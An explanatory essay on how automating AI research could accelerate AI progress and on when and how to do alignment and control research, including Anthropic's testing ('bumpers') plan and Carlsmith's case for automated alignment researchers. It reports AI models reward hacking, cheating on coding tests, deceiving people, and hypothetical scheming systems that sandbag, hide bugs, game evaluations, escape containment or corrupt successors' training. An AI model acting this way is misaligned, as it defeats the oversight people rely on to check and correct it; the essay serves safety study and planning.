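# Accelerating alignment and AI control research before AI speeds up its own development

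## How AI could speed up its own development, and why safety research has a deadline

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Many people in the field want to do this research sooner, mainly because AI systems already do some of the work of building better AI systems. If their share of that work keeps growing, AI could improve much faster than it does now, and researchers would have less time to learn how to make each new generation safe.

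Safety research consists of alignment research and control research. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. For an AI agent that keeps a small firm's books, this might mean finding a way to train it to report a missing receipt rather than invent an entry to make the accounts balance. Control research tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm even if they turn out to be misaligned. A control researcher would suppose that the bookkeeping agent may be trying to steal, and would add a second program that holds every large payment until a person approves it. Capability research makes AI systems more able, whatever people use them for. It might enable the agent to close a whole year's accounts when it could previously manage only a month's.

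The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly distinguishes shaping an AI's motivations (alignment) from restricting its options (control). The line between safety research and capability research is less clear. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began largely as alignment work. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) nevertheless lists it among the biggest software advances in language models, because it turned text predictors into useful assistants.

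### The algorithmic feedback loop

Developers can improve AI by using more computing power ("compute") or by improving the software. Software here means nearly everything except the chips, including the model's structure, the training method, the data, and the tools that developers build around a finished model.

The algorithmic feedback loop works through software improvements alone. A developer with a fixed stock of chips uses them to run AI systems as researchers. These systems find an improvement, such as a training method that reaches the same performance with half the computation. The developer uses it to build its next system, and the same chips can now run more copies or more capable ones. This larger or better workforce then looks for the next improvement.

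Growth through chips is slower. New chips take years to design, make and install in data centres, whereas a developer can put a better AI system to work on research almost at once, as Chan, Winter and colleagues point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Chips also have their own feedback loop. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an explainer from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a loop in which AI workers earn revenue that buys more chips, which then run more AI workers. The evidence for this loop is stronger than for the algorithmic one, but people who think chips and robots will drive the change expect it to take five to twenty years, while the usual guess for the algorithmic loop is months.

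The algorithmic loop is worth taking seriously partly because so many AI researchers could work on it. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. A model produces roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day, so those chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. The estimate could be about ten times too high or too low. It also assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers will need about as much computation as today's systems, which may be wrong at first. Eth and Davidson note that if an early system needed thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of expert thought, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. They expect the computation needed to fall quickly afterwards.

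### A simple model

A large workforce makes progress fast, but progress doesn't necessarily keep getting faster, because improvements also get harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the second doubling takes only three papers, it lasts 1.5 months, and progress accelerates. The tipping point is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

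The general version has one parameter, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative research input means all the research done on the problem so far. Software efficiency doubles when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI system, or when some other improvement helps research by the same amount.

One doubling of software requires 1/r doublings of cumulative research, so the running total has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each software doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it. Meanwhile the AI workforce has doubled, which halves the time. So each doubling takes

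2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. With a first doubling of six months, the numbers come out like this:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.0, 2.4 | 26 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 | about 27 years |

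At r = 1.5, the doubling times shrink fast enough that even an endless series of doublings would take only 6 ÷ (1 − 0.794), or about 29 months. Taken literally, the model implies that software would become infinitely good in under two and a half years. That can't happen, because chip speed is limited and researchers have to solve some problems in order. The model must therefore break down at some point before month 29, but we can't use it to work out when.

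Researchers estimate r by comparing the historical growth of software efficiency with the growth of the field that produced it. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, so the historical data don't rule out the acceleration fizzling out.

The formula also assumes that twice as many AI researchers produce results twice as fast. Davidson and Houlden (2025) drop this assumption in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* by adding a parameter p, the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the workforce doubles. The ratio becomes 2^(p(1/r − 1)), so whether progress accelerates still depends only on r, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on p. Their median for p is 0.3, because researchers working in parallel duplicate effort and experiments need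 compute as well as ideas. At r = 1.5 and p = 0.3, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and the whole series takes about 90 months instead of 29.

Chan and colleagues' worked example gives the opposite result under the simple formula. It sets compute limits aside and uses a value equivalent to p = 1.4. The first doubling takes four and a half months, each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months. Doubling the AI workforce makes progress about 1.2 times as fast under Davidson and Houlden's median estimate and 2.6 times as fast under the figures in Chan and colleagues' example. Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence on how much duplicated work slows research, so any date taken from a model of this kind depends on a guess.

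### What the model leaves out

Compute for experiments is probably the most serious omission. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and the historical estimates of r come from years when the supply of chips grew very fast, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the chips. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that the loop cannot take off if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unknown whether they do. Eth and Davidson are fairly hopeful that small experiments can substitute for large ones. Their best example is that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

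The size of the correction matters a great deal, as one estimate shows. Davidson and Houlden start with r = 1.4, a figure for image recognition. They raise it to about 4 because better training also produces more capable models and because developers keep improving models after the main training run. They then lower it to 1.2 to account for fixed hardware and for returns that worsen over time. Without the adjustment for more capable models, which doubles the figure, the same calculation would have given a result well below 1.

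The simple formula keeps r constant, which allows for diminishing returns only at a steady rate. But software must at some point approach the best that a given set of chips can do, so Davidson and Houlden let r decline with each doubling until it reaches zero at a ceiling. In their median case, progress speeds up at first and later slows. They place the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first systems able to fully automate AI research, and admit that this range involves a fair amount of guesswork.

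Experiments and training runs also take time. A large training run can last three months or more, but in the model with r = 1.5, doublings take less than three months by the fifth one. Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs instead of improving models. When Davidson and Houlden included this tradeoff in their simulation, the results hardly changed.

The formula starts from full automation, but there is work that AI cannot yet do. If AI did nine tenths of a project instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old speed, the project would go only ten times faster, however good the AI became at its share. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this problem. It separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on those tasks. In this model,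 gains in efficiency alone eventually stop speeding up research because people still have to do the remaining tasks, so a lasting acceleration needs gains in both. Eth and Davidson offer the partial answer that once AI does 95% of the tasks, all the human researchers can move to the last 5%, which then gets twenty times as much human effort as before.

Progress could also come in bursts. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) imagine a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. The efficiency of the whole process rises quickly until the other part accounts for most of the cost, and then the rapid gains end. They also think AI could get much better at optimising algorithms without improving comparably at other work. Their rough calibration suggests that the self-improvement loop is not yet strong enough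 to sustain itself, though it is strengthening.

Some critics go further and argue that diminishing returns, or basic constraints on self-improvement, rule out a rapid escape from human understanding and control. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites the AI researcher François Chollet as one of them. We can't refute these critics with the model, because their objection amounts to a claim that r is below 1 or soon will be, and there is too little data to settle that.

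### Two loops and a deadline

Carlsmith brings in safety by adding a second loop beside the first. He distinguishes the capability frontier, the most capable AI that anyone has built, from the safety range, the span of capability that people know how to handle safely. Things go well as long as the frontier stays inside the range.

In the capability loop, better AI does better capability research, which pushes the frontier outward. In the safety loop, people use AI systems that are still safe to help with alignment research, risk evaluation, and tools for enforcing limits. That work widens the safety range or helps people hold the frontier back, so they can safely use more capable AI to do more of it. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capability loop at every stage, not only at the start.

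The simple model shows why, using invented numbers. Suppose safety research starts with a lead of four doublings, meaning people could safely handle software sixteen times better than today's. Suppose human researchers then add one doubling every six months, which is also the frontier's initial pace. At r = 1, the lead lasts indefinitely. At r = 1.5, a lead of four doublings is gone after about 25 months, and a lead of eight after 27 or 28. The four extra doublings, which would take human researchers two years, make the lead last about three months longer. No lead of any size lasts past month 29 unless safety research also speeds up or somebody slows the frontier. Nobody can measure safety in doublings of software, so the specific months are only illustrative, but accelerating development would eventually overtake steady safety research whatever units were used.

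Safety research has a deadline because it has to be ready for a given level of AI capability before frontier systems reach that level. The time available shrinks as AI takes over more capability research. The argument depends on several premises, and people who reject it dispute different ones.

The case for a deadline depends on capability research speeding up a great deal, and for long enough to matter, but it does not strictly require r to be above 1. Eth and Davidson work through a case in which full automation cuts the doubling time to one month and r is 0.7. Each doubling takes longer than the last (30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days), but software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year. A feedback loop that slows down could therefore produce this much progress if it started fast enough. Davidson and Houlden expect the speedup to last through several tenfold improvements in algorithms,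 but they report that the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt it would last beyond one.

The argument also assumes that more capable systems will need safety work that nobody has done yet. If the methods that keep today's systems in check also worked on far more capable ones, the safety range would already be very wide and the frontier could safely advance at any speed. Carlsmith restricts his warning to relatively hard versions of the alignment problem, which seems right. Nobody knows how hard the problem is, and the argument probably depends more on this assumption than on any estimate of r.

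A third requirement is that safety research does not speed up to match. If AI were equally useful for safety and capabilities research, and developers used it equally on both, a safety lead could survive any acceleration. But some safety work is hard to speed up, because people have to understand results, approve decisions and write rules. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this by replaying the century from 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. AI advisers might help, but people would still have to make the decisions, and institutions built for a slower pace would have to carry them out.

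The argument also depends on a prediction that companies and governments won't hold back frontier AI development for long, which could turn out to be wrong.

Finally, the argument assumes that missing the deadline would be hard to undo, unlike many missed deadlines in engineering. Chan and colleagues give reasons to think it could be, because misaligned systems that do AI research might corrupt the training of their successors or escape the environments meant to contain them, and people who have withdrawn from the research might no longer have the skill to notice. If the damage were easy to repair, there would still be a reason to hurry, but a late solution would do nearly as well as an early one.

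People who accept the argument respond to it in three ways, often in combination. They can put more human researchers and money into safety research now, while people can still keep up with frontier AI development. They can, as Carlsmith recommends, hand safety research to AI systems as soon as those systems can do it safely, so that it uses the same fast labour as capability research. Or they can slow capability research through company policy, law or international agreement, so that safety research has more time to get ahead.

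## The case for more human safety research now

Many people who want more human safety research now expect AI systems to eventually do far more of it than humans ever could. They want humans to start now because they think some of the work will take years no matter how much AI labour arrives later, and that nobody will be able to use that labour safely without early human work.

### Work that takes calendar time

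Extra researchers shorten a project only if they can work on different parts of it at once. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, doubts that adding researchers helps much with deep theoretical problems. She told 80,000 Hours that the solution may need several leaps, each hard to think of before somebody has made the last one. If a hundred AI systems work in parallel and one makes the first leap, all hundred start looking for the next, and three or four leaps still remain.

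AI systems that think faster would get through each step sooner, but this would do little to speed up work that has to wait for factories or other people. Cotra gives stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines as an example of work that depends on factories. She also imagines AI systems finding an agreement that would suit both the US and China. Officials from the two countries would probably still have to meet, discuss it and ratify it. They would also have to think of asking the AI systems for it, and Cotra expects an idea such as a treaty to slow AI progress to need years of discussion before decision-makers treat it as an option. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that some problems created by fast AI progress will arrive before any aligned superintelligence that could solve them.

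Technical safety work can be slow because researchers have trouble studying a failure that no model has shown yet. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, suggests starting early by building "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw. He worries most that training AI on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, could produce a system with its own goals that pretends to be aligned so that training doesn't change them. Developers had done little training of this kind when he wrote, but he thought researchers could probably already study the problem in model organisms. Researchers who start early have time to try another remedy if the first fails, before the real problem appears.

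### Vetting the first automated researchers

An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human help. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) explains why misalignment in the first of these systems would be so harmful. They will take on the first AI-run alignment projects that people depend on. If they are well aligned, later alignment work gets much easier. If they are inclined to sabotage the work or hide what they can do, at best the developer notices and loses the use of its best tools. At worst, the developer trusts them and they damage the research in ways that nobody notices or can undo.

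People need good checks on AI systems before they hand safety research over to them. Weaker AI systems can help build those checks, but the system being checked can't, because nobody yet has good reason to trust its help.

The essay's own plan is named after the bumpers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. A developer trains a model as well as current methods allow and audits it several times during training with many different tests. Some examine its behaviour, and others use interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. If a test finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, rewinds the training, changes it and tries again. Monitoring continues after release. Anthropic did a small version of this with its model Claude 3.7. Tests on partly trained versions found reward hacking on coding tasks, where the model scored well without doing what the tasks were meant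 to measure. Changes to the training partly fixed it.

The plan needs many tests because each retry gives a misaligned model another chance to pass them all. As an invented example, say every retry produces another misaligned model and each test independently misses it 30% of the time. Two tests both miss it 9% of the time, so the chance that at least one misaligned model passes in five attempts is about 38%. With six tests, that chance is about 0.4%. Anthropic similarly thinks that a developer with a full set of excellent tests could plausibly run the loop thousands of times, while one with two or three might pass a misaligned model within a handful of runs.

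In practice the tests won't be independent. A model that can tell when it is being tested might beat several of them at once, so the sixth test would add much less than I estimated. The essay proposes that a "red team" look for shared weaknesses by building a deliberately misaligned model that tries to pass every test. If the red team succeeds, the developer knows what to repair, but a failure is only indirect evidence of safety because the team has tried only a few of the many possible misaligned models.

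The case for bumpers also rests on the claim that people can detect dangerous misalignment in systems of roughly human ability. As of 2025, Anthropic had seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that would clearly have escaped thorough testing, but Hubinger thinks the cases so far have been the easy ones. The models mostly revealed their misalignment in their written reasoning (the step-by-step text a model produces before it answers or acts), and he expects later models to conceal it better. Anthropic expects bumpers to become less effective once AI is much better than people at reasoning, and hopes that by then trustworthy automated researchers will be helping to find a replacement.

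Hubinger calls automating alignment research "a very good plan", but he thinks people still need to work on the hard problems. Automation will probably come gradually, so people may still be doing much of the research when those problems arise. People may also have to solve some of them before they can align the automated researcher. Those who haven't worked on the hard problems won't know what they are building it for or be able to judge how well it is doing.

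How much research AI can safely do depends partly on preparation. A developer with good checks can use a more capable system, give it more freedom and rely on more of its output. If people have also broken a vague problem into well-defined pieces, they can assign those pieces to thousands of AI systems as soon as the systems are available.

Early work may matter most for getting the handover of safety work to AI right. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny consider what happens if people hand almost all safety work and strategy to AI. They tentatively give this approach a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only about a month's lead over rivals, provided the first systems are good enough. But they think doing this in a rush poses huge risks, and would much rather have more time for safety work.

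### Will later AI labour dwarf anything done now?

The main objection is that humans can do little safety research now compared with what AI might do later. As Yegon Kim writes in *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress*, if automated research becomes powerful enough, a year of today's alignment progress might take a day. People could then spend their careers on work that AI would quickly redo.

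The objection depends on how much AI labor goes to safety before the deadline, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 200 people work on safety for the three years before AI can automate research, for a total of 600 researcher-years. Then 10,000 AI copies, each as good as one of these people but ten times as fast, work for half a year before the deadline, for a total of 50,000 researcher-years. If the company assigns 5% of that to safety, safety research gets 2,500 researcher-years, about four times what the people did.

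At 1%, it gets only 500, less than the human total. The two are equal at 1.2%. Different kinds of work also give very different comparisons:

| Kind of work | People, over three years | AI, over half a year |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible among many researchers, 5% of AI labour | 600 researcher-years | 2,500 researcher-years |
| Divisible among many researchers, 1% of AI labour | 600 researcher-years | 500 researcher-years |
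| A strict sequence of insights | 3 years of thought | 5 years of thought |
| Waiting on outside events | 3 years | 6 months |

When each insight depends on the one before, extra copies of an AI system don't help, but its tenfold speed does. AI still gets further than people do, but not by much, so a human head start can determine whether a problem is solved in time. If a problem needs six years of sequential thought, AI systems would miss the deadline starting from nothing but meet it if they could build on three years of human work. When work has to wait on outside events, speed doesn't help either, and people who start now have six times as long as the AI systems will.

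The 1% case is plausible. According to the notes to Cotra's interview, *Every AI Company's Safety Plan is 'Use AI to Make AI Safe'*, the companies say they will redirect AI labour to safety, but none has committed to a particular fraction. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith lists too little time and too little investment among the ways automation could fail even once a good enough system exists. He takes these practical failures extremely seriously and admits he has no clever answer to them.

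The half-year is also a guess. Cotra thinks that plans to use AI for safety need at least six months or a year in which AI is very useful but not yet uncontrollable. If that period lasted two weeks, 5% of the AI labour in the example would come to about 190 researcher-years. If it lasted two years, the total would be 10,000, and the objection would be much stronger.

Adding up researcher-years may be the wrong way to compare human and AI research. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, 2025) contrasts two models. In the additive model, human and AI work count toward the same total, and only that total matters. In the multiplicative model, people increasingly direct and judge the work of AI systems, so what they already understand makes all the later work more useful. In the example, early work that made the AI systems 24% more productive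 at safety research would add 600 researcher-years, as much as the 200 people produced directly.

Judging the work could easily become the bottleneck. Five percent of the AI workforce is 500 copies, which at ten times human speed do the work of 5,000 researchers. Each of the 200 people would have to oversee the equivalent of 25 researchers' output. If they could check only a fifth of it well enough to rely on, the usable total would fall from 2,500 researcher-years to 500.

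One commenter replying to Gietelink Oldenziel agrees that human supervision matters but disagrees about what people should learn. The commenter doubts that expertise in a particular problem will be the bottleneck for long, and thinks people should work on scalable oversight, meaning methods that let weaker supervisors judge work they could not do or fully check themselves. Better oversight would let developers use stronger models at the same level of risk, which would help with every research problem at once. Gietelink Oldenziel answers that nobody knows how to measure that risk, and that learning to do so would itself take fundamental research. I think the commenter is right about where most of the effort should go, but Gietelink Oldenziel's answer is a fair warning against treating oversight as finished once the tests look good.

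The objection does hold for some current work. If a project is easy to divide, easy to check and not needed until after automation, people might as well leave it for AI. The case for human research now is much stronger for projects that don't meet all three conditions.

### Does alignment research speed up capabilities?

Another objection is that early work, though useful, brings the deadline closer. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training on people's ratings that turned language models into useful assistants.

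Paul Christiano defends his decision to work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argues that RLHF mattered little commercially because imitation learning, which trains a model to copy good examples, worked nearly as well. One commenter found this baffling so soon after the success of ChatGPT, which they credited mostly to RLHF. They guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation.

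They are partly answering different questions. RLHF could have made ChatGPT much better even if a rival would soon have built something similar by imitation. In that case the research sped up the race by some months, and only those months count against it. Nobody can measure how many there were. But given how central RLHF became, the claim that it barely mattered now looks weak. Defenders of the research have a better argument in saying that somebody else would soon have built a similar product.

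*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* warns that it is very easy to excuse capability research by saying it will happen soon anyway, and that this defence is hard to check. It calls for overwhelmingly convincing arguments before anyone advances capabilities for the sake of alignment. Christiano also says that RLHF research isn't automatically good on balance and that alignment research should address real alignment problems.

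Safety research as a whole may speed up capability research only slightly. Suppose that one AI researcher in twenty works on safety, and that their work advances capabilities a fifth as much as direct capabilities work would. Stopping all safety research would then slow capability research by about 1%, or 11 days over three years. Gaining 11 days would not justify giving up all safety research. But this is an average, and a single technique can advance capabilities far more than the rest, as RLHF may have done.

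People who stress calendar time have particular reason to worry about such a technique. If it brings the deadline forward by a month, a group of 200 researchers loses only 17 researcher-years of work, which AI could easily make up later. But people negotiating a treaty or working through a sequence of hard ideas also lose a month, and extra labour later can't replace the negotiators' lost time.

Kim raises a harder problem for this view. Automated researchers are useful only if somebody can tell good research from bad, and AI systems may learn to game the evaluation. Alignment research that solves this problem will therefore also help companies automate AI research in general. Kim would even welcome it if the problem went unsolved for a long time. Kim argues that the first automated researchers would then try to deceive their evaluators, get caught fairly easily and prove useless, which would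 give society time to prepare.

That would be a good outcome if developers did catch them. Anthropic worries about a system that does useful capability research but quietly does bad safety research, without anyone noticing the difference. Holding back the checks would then leave the capability loop running and remove the means of detecting the bad safety research. So I don't think the spillover is a good reason not to build the checks, though it is a reason to prefer checks that mainly expose misbehaviour over methods that mainly make a model more useful.

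### What to do first

The commenter who recommended scalable oversight also suggests three kinds of work to do before automation arrives. The first is whatever people need to use automated researchers safely. The second is work that AI will struggle to speed up, such as conceptual research and policy. The third is work that AI can't speed up yet but could after people spend a few years making the problem more precise.

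On the view set out here, the checks on automated researchers should come first because they have the earliest deadline. That means building several different ways to detect misalignment and having red teams attack them together. This early work also includes control research, which Hubinger treats as a second layer of defence that could let people get useful work from a system even if aligning it has partly failed.

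Kim would add benchmarks for properties such as honesty and stable goals, to give future automated researchers something to aim at. He thinks designing good benchmarks takes deep understanding and may be hard to automate. A benchmark also has to withstand a very capable system trying to cheat on it. One method is to plant weaknesses in a coding task and see whether the model exploits them, but catching a superhuman model this way would take traps subtler than humans could design. No fixed test built today is likely to last, so Kim wants people to develop a process for updating the tests with help from trustworthy AI.

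Policy work, recruitment of research teams and work on slow conceptual problems should start at the same time, even though their results may come much later. So should negotiations over how much AI labour companies will give to safety. In the example, raising the share from 1% to 5% adds 2,000 researcher-years, more than three times what the 200 people produce in three years. Companies will probably find it easier to promise a larger share now than during a race, when any AI researcher assigned to safety could instead help them stay ahead.

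## The case for handing safety research to AI early

Few people do safety research. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, about 100 researchers were working full time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about 600 by 2025. Chan and colleagues think OpenAI's chips could run 20 million automated researchers. If OpenAI assigned a thousandth of them to safety, that would be 20,000, more than thirty times the whole field in 2025. Advocates of an early handoff don't expect recruitment to close that gap, so they want today's researchers to concentrate on building AI systems that can do the work and that people have good reason to trust with it.

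### OpenAI's Superalignment programme

Jan Leike proposed an early version of the idea in 2022, when he was head of alignment at OpenAI. He borrowed the business term "minimum viable product", meaning the simplest version of a product that is still useful. He reasoned that people might never solve the whole alignment problem themselves, but could perhaps build an AI system good enough at alignment research, and well enough aligned, to help them align the next one. Judging an idea is often easier than having it, so people could ask the system for a thousand proposals and keep the best.

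In July 2023 OpenAI turned this into a programme. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. It would first build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on vast amounts of compute. Existing methods such as RLHF wouldn't be enough, because they rely on people being able to judge what a model does.

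To align the first automated researcher, the team needed a way to train it on tasks that people struggle to judge. The team planned to have other AI systems help judge these tasks, and to study how a model trained on tasks people can supervise behaves on tasks they can't. It would then search automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings in the model. Finally, the team would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its checks caught them.

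OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Nobody told the team what that meant, according to a source quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). It could have meant 20% in each year, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If, hypothetically, the company's compute had tripled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been 7% of the total after one year and less than 1% after three.

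The team never came close to getting even that. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the lack of chips held back its more ambitious ideas. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its members to other work. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

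The programme ended before anyone could find out whether its technical plan would work, so its failure is better evidence about how companies behave than about automated research. The company's public promise had come to depend on Sutskever's standing within it. Kahn's sources said that he was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute, and he stopped directing its work after the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023.

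### Leike's present goal

Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, and his goal has changed little. In *Alignment is not solved*, an essay from January 2026, he argues that people can leave the problem of aligning superintelligence to a model they build. This model has to be as good as they are at alignment research, and aligned well enough that they trust it to do this research more than they trust themselves. Researchers will be able to understand its work, because it will be working in their field at about their level. If people could ever have worked out how to align superintelligence, the model can too.

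He had been much less hopeful a year earlier. Some models trained heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, were cheating on coding tests and deceiving people. He wrote a worried memo to his colleagues about it. Anthropic then tracked the problem by having one AI agent try to provoke bad behaviour from a model while another judged the outcome. On this measure, its models improved greatly between May and November 2025, mostly through simple changes to training. Over the same year, Claude took over nearly all the team's research coding. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

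Leike admits that this was alignment "on easy mode", because people could still understand what the models produced. Anthropic also spent much of 2025 working on hard-to-supervise tasks and made little progress. These tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. Alignment research is one of these tasks, which looks like a serious problem for the plan.

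He answers that researchers have already found ways to measure progress in many parts of the field. Where they haven't, a model with poor research taste could try many ideas, and people could pick out the interesting results and have the model repeat those experiments many times. This works better for experiments than for arguments, because repeating an experiment can expose a fluke, but asking a model for the same argument again doesn't help if it makes the same mistake each time.

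In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest at the race to build superintelligence, his colleague Evan Hubinger replied publicly that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to find one, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Leike also calls the problem unsolved, and wants automated researchers to find the solution. People would then have to recognise a good solution that they had not been able to find themselves.

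### Why Carlsmith prefers the indirect route

Carlsmith examined this difficulty at length in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025). At the time, he worked at the funder now called Coefficient Giving. He announced his move to Anthropic that November in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

He starts with the race between the capability loop and the safety loop. He argues that once AI does most capability research, human safety researchers will be too slow and too few to keep up, unless the problem turns out to be small or developers hold back for longer than he expects.

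He then compares two routes. On the direct route, people work out how to align a superintelligence by themselves. On the indirect route, they first build an AI system that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as top human experts, then solve the rest with its help. People who can align a superintelligence should also be able to align this less demanding system, but they might manage that and still be unable to align a superintelligence alone. So the indirect route could work in every case where the direct one could, and in some others.

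That comparison covers only difficulty. The indirect route also carries the risk that people will trust the first system when they shouldn't. But Carlsmith doesn't assume that people would leave everything to it. They could keep reviewing its research as it appeared and step in when they found a problem, so their slower pace wouldn't necessarily hold up the work.

### Automating the checkable work first

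How much of alignment research AI can safely do depends, for Carlsmith, largely on how well people can check it. Developers can train a model directly on verdicts about its work. Even if they don't, being able to tell good work from bad lets them keep adjusting the system until it does what they want. He sorts research by the way people check it:

| Kind of research | How people check it | Example from alignment |
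|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They see whether a clear measure has improved | Lowering the rate at which a model cheats on tests |
| "Normal science" | They ask whether the experiment was sound, whether the explanation fits the data and what it predicts | Planting a hidden objective in a model and seeing which auditing methods find it |
| Conceptual research | They think about it and argue | Deciding which dangers a safety plan has to cover |

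The categories sort research by how its results can be checked, not by how clever it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith wouldn't count it as conceptual research, because other physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions. In philosophy and in forecasting the distant future, people have no such test when they need one, and they go on disagreeing.

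Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the first two kinds. People have a good record of judging experimental science, and AI models are unusually convenient to study because alignment researchers can look inside a model, change it and rerun an experiment at computer speed, often with much less compute than capability research needs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, have since given automated researchers such work, using public benchmarks to judge whether a fix succeeded.

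He worries about conceptual alignment research, and expects that reaching superintelligence will require a good deal of it. But he thinks people could probably build the first automated researcher without major conceptual breakthroughs. He proposes automating experimental alignment research, doing an enormous amount of it, and using much of that work to find better ways of checking conceptual research.

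Researchers could test methods of scalable oversight on questions whose answers somebody already knows. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other specialities, who can't judge string theory well, would then try to reach the same results with the model's help. If one method led them to the right answers much more often than another, it would be a better candidate for research nobody can check. In philosophy, researchers could plant a subtle mistake in an argument, find people who miss it, and see whether AI assistance helps them notice it.

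Automated researchers could also study the system that produces the work. Carlsmith compares this to a detective judging an alibi, who believes a long and consistent story partly because the suspect probably couldn't have invented it. The same story from a superintelligence would prove very little. Similarly, alignment research deserves more trust if people have good evidence that the model was honestly trying to get it right. That evidence might come from interpretability, or from training a model on easy problems and seeing how it behaves on harder ones that people can still check.

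The proposal depends on these results carrying over to alignment research. Somebody already understood each planted mistake, but the most important mistakes in alignment may be ones nobody has thought of. String theory also has mathematics that experts can check, unlike much conceptual alignment research. Success on such tests would be a reason for more confidence in AI-made conceptual research, but deciding how much more would itself require conceptual judgment.

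### How the plan could fail

Poor checking could ruin automated research even if no AI system had harmful goals. A model might learn to tell reviewers what they already believe, or to game the metric they use. Reviewers might also not know how to judge a proposal. Capability research has these problems too, so companies have a reason to solve them. But while a company can try again after a bad idea causes a training run to fail, it may not get another chance after relying on a flawed argument that a dangerous model is safe.

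Scheming, in which a model strategically pursues a hidden objective, would make the model's work much harder to check. Reviewers who can catch an employee's honest mistakes may miss bugs that the employee has carefully hidden. A scheming model could also hold back its best ideas, and reviewing the work it hands over would not recover them. Or it could use its access to escape or manipulate the people around it.

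Carlsmith gives three ways around this. The first capable systems might not scheme, and when he wrote, he thought it quite unlikely that current models did. If those first systems do scheme, people might detect it and train it out. As a last resort, people could try to get useful research from a scheming system while closely restricting what it can do. He finds that prospect frightening and says the first response should be to look for a different plan. Using a scheming system would be least risky for experimental work, where people can check the results without trusting the model.

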